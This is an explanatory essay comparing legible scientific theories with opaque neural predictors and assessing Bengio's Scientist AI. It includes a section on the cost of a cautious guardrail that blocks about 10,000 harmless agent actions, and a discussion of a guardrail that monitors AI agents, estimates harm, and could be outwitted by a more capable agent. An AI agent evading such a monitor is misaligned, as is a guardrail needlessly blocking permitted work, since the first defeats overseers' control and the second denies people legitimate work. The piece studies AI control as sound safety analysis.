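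The opaque models transferred poorly mainly when the gambles changed, rather than the people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had considered the same gambles, the theory and the opaque models transferred about equally well. Training on one group at a time also puts a flexible model at a disadvantage, since a wider collection of gambles would leave fewer gaps in its training data. But for someone with data on only a few kinds of gamble, avoiding the random forest's worst errors on other kinds is worth a 6% larger error on the kinds in the data.

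### Predicting the effect of a change

A compact law that extrapolates well to larger values can still fail when an intervention changes the system. If the Sun's mass doubled, Newton's law predicts that a planet at the same distance would complete an orbit in 71% of the time it takes now. Kepler's third law, with its old constant, would predict no change, because the constant depends on the Sun's mass. Kepler's law extrapolated correctly to Neptune, but it fails here because it describes the orbits without describing the force that produces them.

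The transformer trained by Vafa and colleagues had a similar weakness. Besides searching for its law of force, they made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They briefly retrained the network on each dataset and examined its answers for the remaining cases. If the network had learned to represent situations by those quantities, it would have given similar answers for similar situations. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

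When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the formula search found Newton's law from its predicted forces, so the task was possible. Training a transformer on systems of just two bodies with more similar masses did not help. The search then found a force proportional to m₁/e^r, which leaves out one of the masses and depends on distance in the wrong way.

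None of these tests changed a mass mid-orbit, so they are only indirect evidence about interventions. They also don't show that every network would fail, since the version that Liu and colleagues limited to recent positions did learn to represent forces. That version should predict more accurately when a spacecraft fires its engine, because positions from before the burn no longer describe the orbit. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, 张 (2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, thinks AI systems still can't infer general laws from sparse data as Newton did.

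Economists often have to predict the effects of untried policies. If a tax has never varied, a flexible model has no data from which to learn its effect. But an economist can assume that shoppers respond to a tax as they would to any other price rise, and use past prices to predict the revenue. In 1974, Daniel McFadden made a forecast of this general kind when he predicted demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system. Andrews and colleagues explain how researchers could measure the reliability of such forecasts, but this requires many past forecasts with known outcomes, and their own data include no interventions.

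Few studies directly compare legible and opaque models on interventions. Results from biology suggest that training data strongly affect how well a model predicts them. AlphaFold 3, trained mostly on natural proteins, often predicted that a molecule would stay in a binding site that had been altered so that it could no longer hold the molecule. Some networks trained on thousands of deliberate gene changes predicted the effects of other gene changes better than simple rules did.

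When real data lack the cases someone needs, a theory can sometimes supply them. Zhang and colleagues suggest training weather networks on extreme events from physical simulations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, took a similar approach to pricing financial options. They trained a network on artificial data from an economic theory, then adjusted it using real prices. The network was substantially more accurate than either the theory or networks trained only on market data, especially when data were scarce or markets unstable. The gains were larger when the theory was not too far wrong, as we would expect, since a network trained on a theory's examples starts with the theory's mistakes.

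## Whether a legible scientist AI could compete, and where it could use opaque predictors

If legible theories are less accurate, an AI built to produce them might not keep its users. The argument has three steps:

1. Users choose the most accurate system they can get.
2. In many valuable domains, the best legible theory is less accurate than the best opaque predictor.
3. An AI limited to legible theories will therefore lose its users to one without that limit.

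Legible theories lose a lot of accuracy on protein structures and on drug candidates with unrelated cores, but little on solid copper. The gap between them and opaque predictors often narrows on data unlike the training set. So the second step holds only in some domains.

The conclusion applies only to an AI that can't use opaque predictors at all, and nobody at LawZero proposes one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a design in which a neural network answers questions and the system can fall back on a fitted predictor where it has no readable theory.

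### When users accept less accuracy

Chemists who test their molecules anyway can use the most accurate model, but a bank may do better with a less accurate one whose reasons its staff can check. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 lending decisions and an opaque system gets 50 of them wrong. A legible system gets 70 wrong, but staff who read its reasons catch 28 of the mistakes, which leaves 42. If reading the reasons costs $50 per decision, the bank spends $50,000 to avoid eight mistakes, so the legible system is cheaper if the average mistake costs more than $6,250.

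That result depends on how many mistakes the staff catch. If they caught 20 or fewer, the opaque system would be cheaper no matter how much each mistake cost. They might also accept a wrong answer because it came with a fluent explanation.

Some users also have to justify their decisions. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, which is easier with a readable scorecard than with a neural network. But a justification doesn't always require a legible theory, and drug regulators can sometimes accept trial results alone.

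In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that a safer but less capable system might still find customers. He thought banking and the military would be natural places for early versions, though he doubted that users would have to give up any capability. Those customers would be paying for reliability, and a legible system isn't automatically reliable.

### Choosing where to be legible

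An AI could be *selectively legible*, calling narrow opaque predictors for some tasks and giving legible theories for others. Four questions help to decide which to use for a given task. The table applies them to the structure of a natural protein and to cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a policy that no government has tried.

| Question | Protein structure | Cooling the planet |
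|---|---|---|
| Can people check the answer before much depends on it? | Yes, by experiment | No, changes in rainfall could take years to measure |
| How narrow is the answer? | Positions of atoms | Temperatures, harvests and politics |
| Is the case like the training data? | Yes, there are more than 200,000 known structures | No, the nearest cases are volcanic eruptions |
| What does an error cost? | Usually a failed experiment | Possibly many people's food supply |

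Protein structure prediction is a good use for an opaque predictor because a biologist can compare the predicted structure with an experimental one without knowing how the network arrived at it. But the answers in the table depend on the question as well as the program. AlphaFold 3 is often wrong about whether a drug will still bind after several mutations, so the AI should present that prediction as a guess to test.

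Part of the legible theory that the cooling policy needs already exists. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 extra watts per square metre, and the Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. Reflecting about 1.7% of that sunlight would therefore offset the doubling on average. Scientists can compare this reasoning with the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. No calculation this short gives the effect on the Indian monsoon or predicts whether governments would stop cutting emissions once the planet had cooled.

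A legible model of an untried policy can still be very uncertain. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes tests of CovidSim, the epidemic simulation that influenced Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown. It had 940 parameters, each standing for something real, such as how easily the infection spreads. Coveney, Edeling and colleagues chose 60 of them and ran the simulation thousands of times with different plausible values. In one scenario, the death toll averaged almost double that of the single run in the report ministers saw, and rare outcomes were five or six times higher.

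However, the tests also showed that three inputs accounted for half to two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: how long people are infected before they become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how quickly people with suspected infections isolate. Ministers could have paid for better measurements of these inputs or argued about them in public. Nobody could have measured or disputed a neural network's weights in this way, even if the network had predicted the same death toll.

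An AI could still use opaque parts in its answer about the cooling policy. For example, a climate simulation might use a neural closure for clouds, as long as researchers first tested the closure against a finer simulation of a planet with dimmed sunlight.

### Predicting harm

The hardest case for selective legibility is the first use Bengio proposes for Scientist AI, as a guardrail on AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the risk that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that risk is too high.

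Suppose an agent working for a bank plans to email every customer about a security fault. The email might protect customers from fraud, or it might frighten them into withdrawing their money. The outcome depends on what customers already believe, what newspapers write and how regulators respond. Short laws are least likely to exist for people and institutions, so the system may be least able to explain the predictions that matter most for safety. The email is also more like the cooling policy than the protein, because nobody can check the prediction in time and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

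Bengio accepts part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can write a formula that equals 1 when an event is harmful and 0 otherwise, at least in matters that involve people and society. His design instead uses questions about harm written in ordinary language.

A domain with no short law can still have a readable account. A risk manager can explain in a paragraph how an email might cause a run on a bank, much as a biologist can explain the lac operon. But that explanation doesn't give the probability that the email will cause a run, which the guardrail needs to decide whether to block it.

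### Calibration and caution

We can use a probability without knowing how a network produced it if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration can partly substitute for legibility, because people can test it by counting outcomes.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a guardrail that assigns a 1% risk to every action is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the harmful ones from the rest. Catastrophes are also too rare for us to estimate their rate by counting them. If a guardrail approves n independent actions and none does harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmless actions, and the result would apply only to similar future actions.

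A guardrail can also use a conservative threshold. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system should withhold an answer if:

ln(odds of harm if it answers / odds of harm if it doesn't) ≥ α

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, and people choose the limit α. If the probability of harm is 0.3% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the left side is 1.1. With α set at 0.5, the system would give no answer.

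Uncertainty should make the system more cautious. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) suggested asking whether the probability of harm lies within a given range. Unlike the question of whether harm will happen, this has a definite answer given the data. If the system isn't confident that the probability is below a set limit, people shouldn't go ahead with the action. This protects them only if the network's confidence is low when its predictions are unreliable. For example, AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were little help in identifying its mistakes about altered binding sites.

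Caution makes the system less useful. Suppose 100 of an agent's next million actions would be harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of those but blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company might switch to a less cautious guardrail, even if the new one's predictions were no more accurate.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example if the agent orders medicine for a hospital. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis. They also note that many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01, and these effects added together, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. They suggest an overall risk budget but leave the details to later work.

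### Uncertainty in a network's weights

A guardrail would be more trustworthy if it came with a good estimate of its own error. Different weights that fit the data equally well give slightly different predictions, which is another case of the Rashomon effect. Researchers often measure this spread by training several networks and comparing them, which takes a lot of computation. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Descours, Guillin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the spread directly, but only for a simple type of network, and illustrates the method on a problem with one input.

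Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, start with one trained network. They find the few combinations of weights that most affect how well it fits the data, much like the stiff combinations in a sloppy model. They then vary the weights along each combination at random, with this variance:

variance = 1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²)

Here λ measures how quickly the fit gets worse along that combination, σ₀² is the variance before taking the data into account, and β sets the weight given to the data. Edeling and Coveney remove the growth of β with the number of data points, which in the standard Bayesian calculation shrinks the variance along these combinations towards zero and makes the network's predictions look far too certain.

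They tried both versions on a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete. With three combinations, their version produced 90% intervals that covered at least 90% of the held-out measurements. The standard version's intervals covered about 60%, even with 50 combinations.

This is a useful result for narrow predictors like the ones a selectively legible AI might call. But Edeling and Coveney chose the number of combinations by checking coverage on the same 103 held-out measurements, so the test doesn't establish how well the intervals would work for a new kind of concrete. Varying the weights also misses any error that all the well-fitting networks share. When Sun and colleagues trained copies of a weather network on data without strong storms, the copies all forecast the strongest storms as much too weak, so comparing them with one another would have given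 false reassurance.

The evidence is weaker still for language models, which a guardrail would probably resemble. Edeling and Coveney tested a small network that writes molecules as strings of text. Varying its weights along three combinations reduced the number of strings that described valid molecules from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. They were testing the network's sensitivity and didn't expect to improve it. They leave chatbot-style models to future work, and Highfield notes that nobody has shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

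### Explanations on request and microscope AI

Users could also ask Scientist AI to explain its estimates of harm, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that another AI could question the explanations. For example, a manager who knows the bank's customers could correct the estimated chance that they will take the email as a sign that the bank is failing.

The explanation might leave out something the network has learned. In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that this is acceptable for safety. He expects that a system with enough data and computing power will sometimes leave things out but won't confidently state a falsehood, so people can treat anything short of a confident "safe" as a warning. But his argument doesn't include an error rate for a system with limited data and computing power.

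In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a more radical option called *microscope AI*, an idea he credited to Chris Olah. Developers train a network to predict but don't use it to make decisions. They study its internal workings, and people act on what the developers learn. Cranmer and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they turned a network's predictions about dark matter into a formula.

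Microscope AI could help with the cooling policy, because scientists would have months to study a network before governments acted. It is a poor fit for a guardrail that has to screen an email in seconds, although researchers might use it beforehand to find general warning signs. It also works only if the network has learned something people can extract, which Vafa and colleagues' transformer apparently had not. Where no short law exists, a complete account of what the network has learned might be nearly as long as its list of weights.

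### Legibility and agency

Whether an AI is legible is separate from whether it is an agent. GraphCast is opaque and only makes predictions, while Adam, a robot that studied yeast, used readable theories and ran its own experiments. If Scientist AI proved less useful than its rivals, the cause might be that it has to explain itself or that it doesn't act.

Many objections to Scientist AI are about agency. Companies want systems that carry out tasks, and a system that never acts can't learn from the results of its own experiments. Bengio replies that a good predictor can still choose experiments by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An experiment removes about 0.53 bits on average if a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, but removes nothing if the chance is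 50% under both.

He also wants to build an agent from the predictor. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then choose among them. It would learn practical skills, such as using a web page, from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He told 80,000 Hours that this version might take years rather than months.

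Researchers could measure the two losses separately. They could estimate the loss from explaining by comparing a predictor's direct answers with the answers it reaches through readable steps on the same questions. They could estimate the loss from not acting by comparing an agent built on the predictor with an ordinary agent of the same size. LawZero hasn't published either comparison.

### Cost, capability and timing

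Bengio doesn't expect Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of network and much the same data. Using it as a monitor would roughly double computing costs if it had to be as capable as the agent it monitors. He points out that using a second large language model as a monitor costs just as much, and he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller.

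Bengio also still expects Scientist AI to be at least as capable as current models, partly because its causal theories should generalize better. The evidence on extrapolation gives this some support, but mainly for theories that capture most of what matters, and the system would first have to find them. In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked him why AI companies weren't investing heavily if the approach was better. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. He published the theory in July 2026, but its claims about accuracy rest on untested assumptions.

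Bengio plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. LawZero would also retrain existing models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. Bengio says that almost any further training lowers most open models' scores on standard tests, probably because their developers had tuned them to those tests. A lower score after retraining therefore wouldn't show that the new method had made a model less capable.

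Wiblin reports that some critics doubt the plan would be as technically sound in practice as in theory, while others think it may arrive too late because leading models are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that even a successful version would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent.

In September 2026, after the interview, LawZero announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. But Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

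Bengio's answer to the worry about timing is to build the guardrail first. An early version might lack the mathematical guarantees but still reduce the risk from other companies' agents, which would allow more time to build the rest. A monitor trained differently may also be less likely than a copy of the agent to overlook the agent's misbehaviour. But Bengio accepts that a much more capable agent could outwit it. A guardrail that takes longer to build will have to judge more capable agents, however well it explains its decisions.
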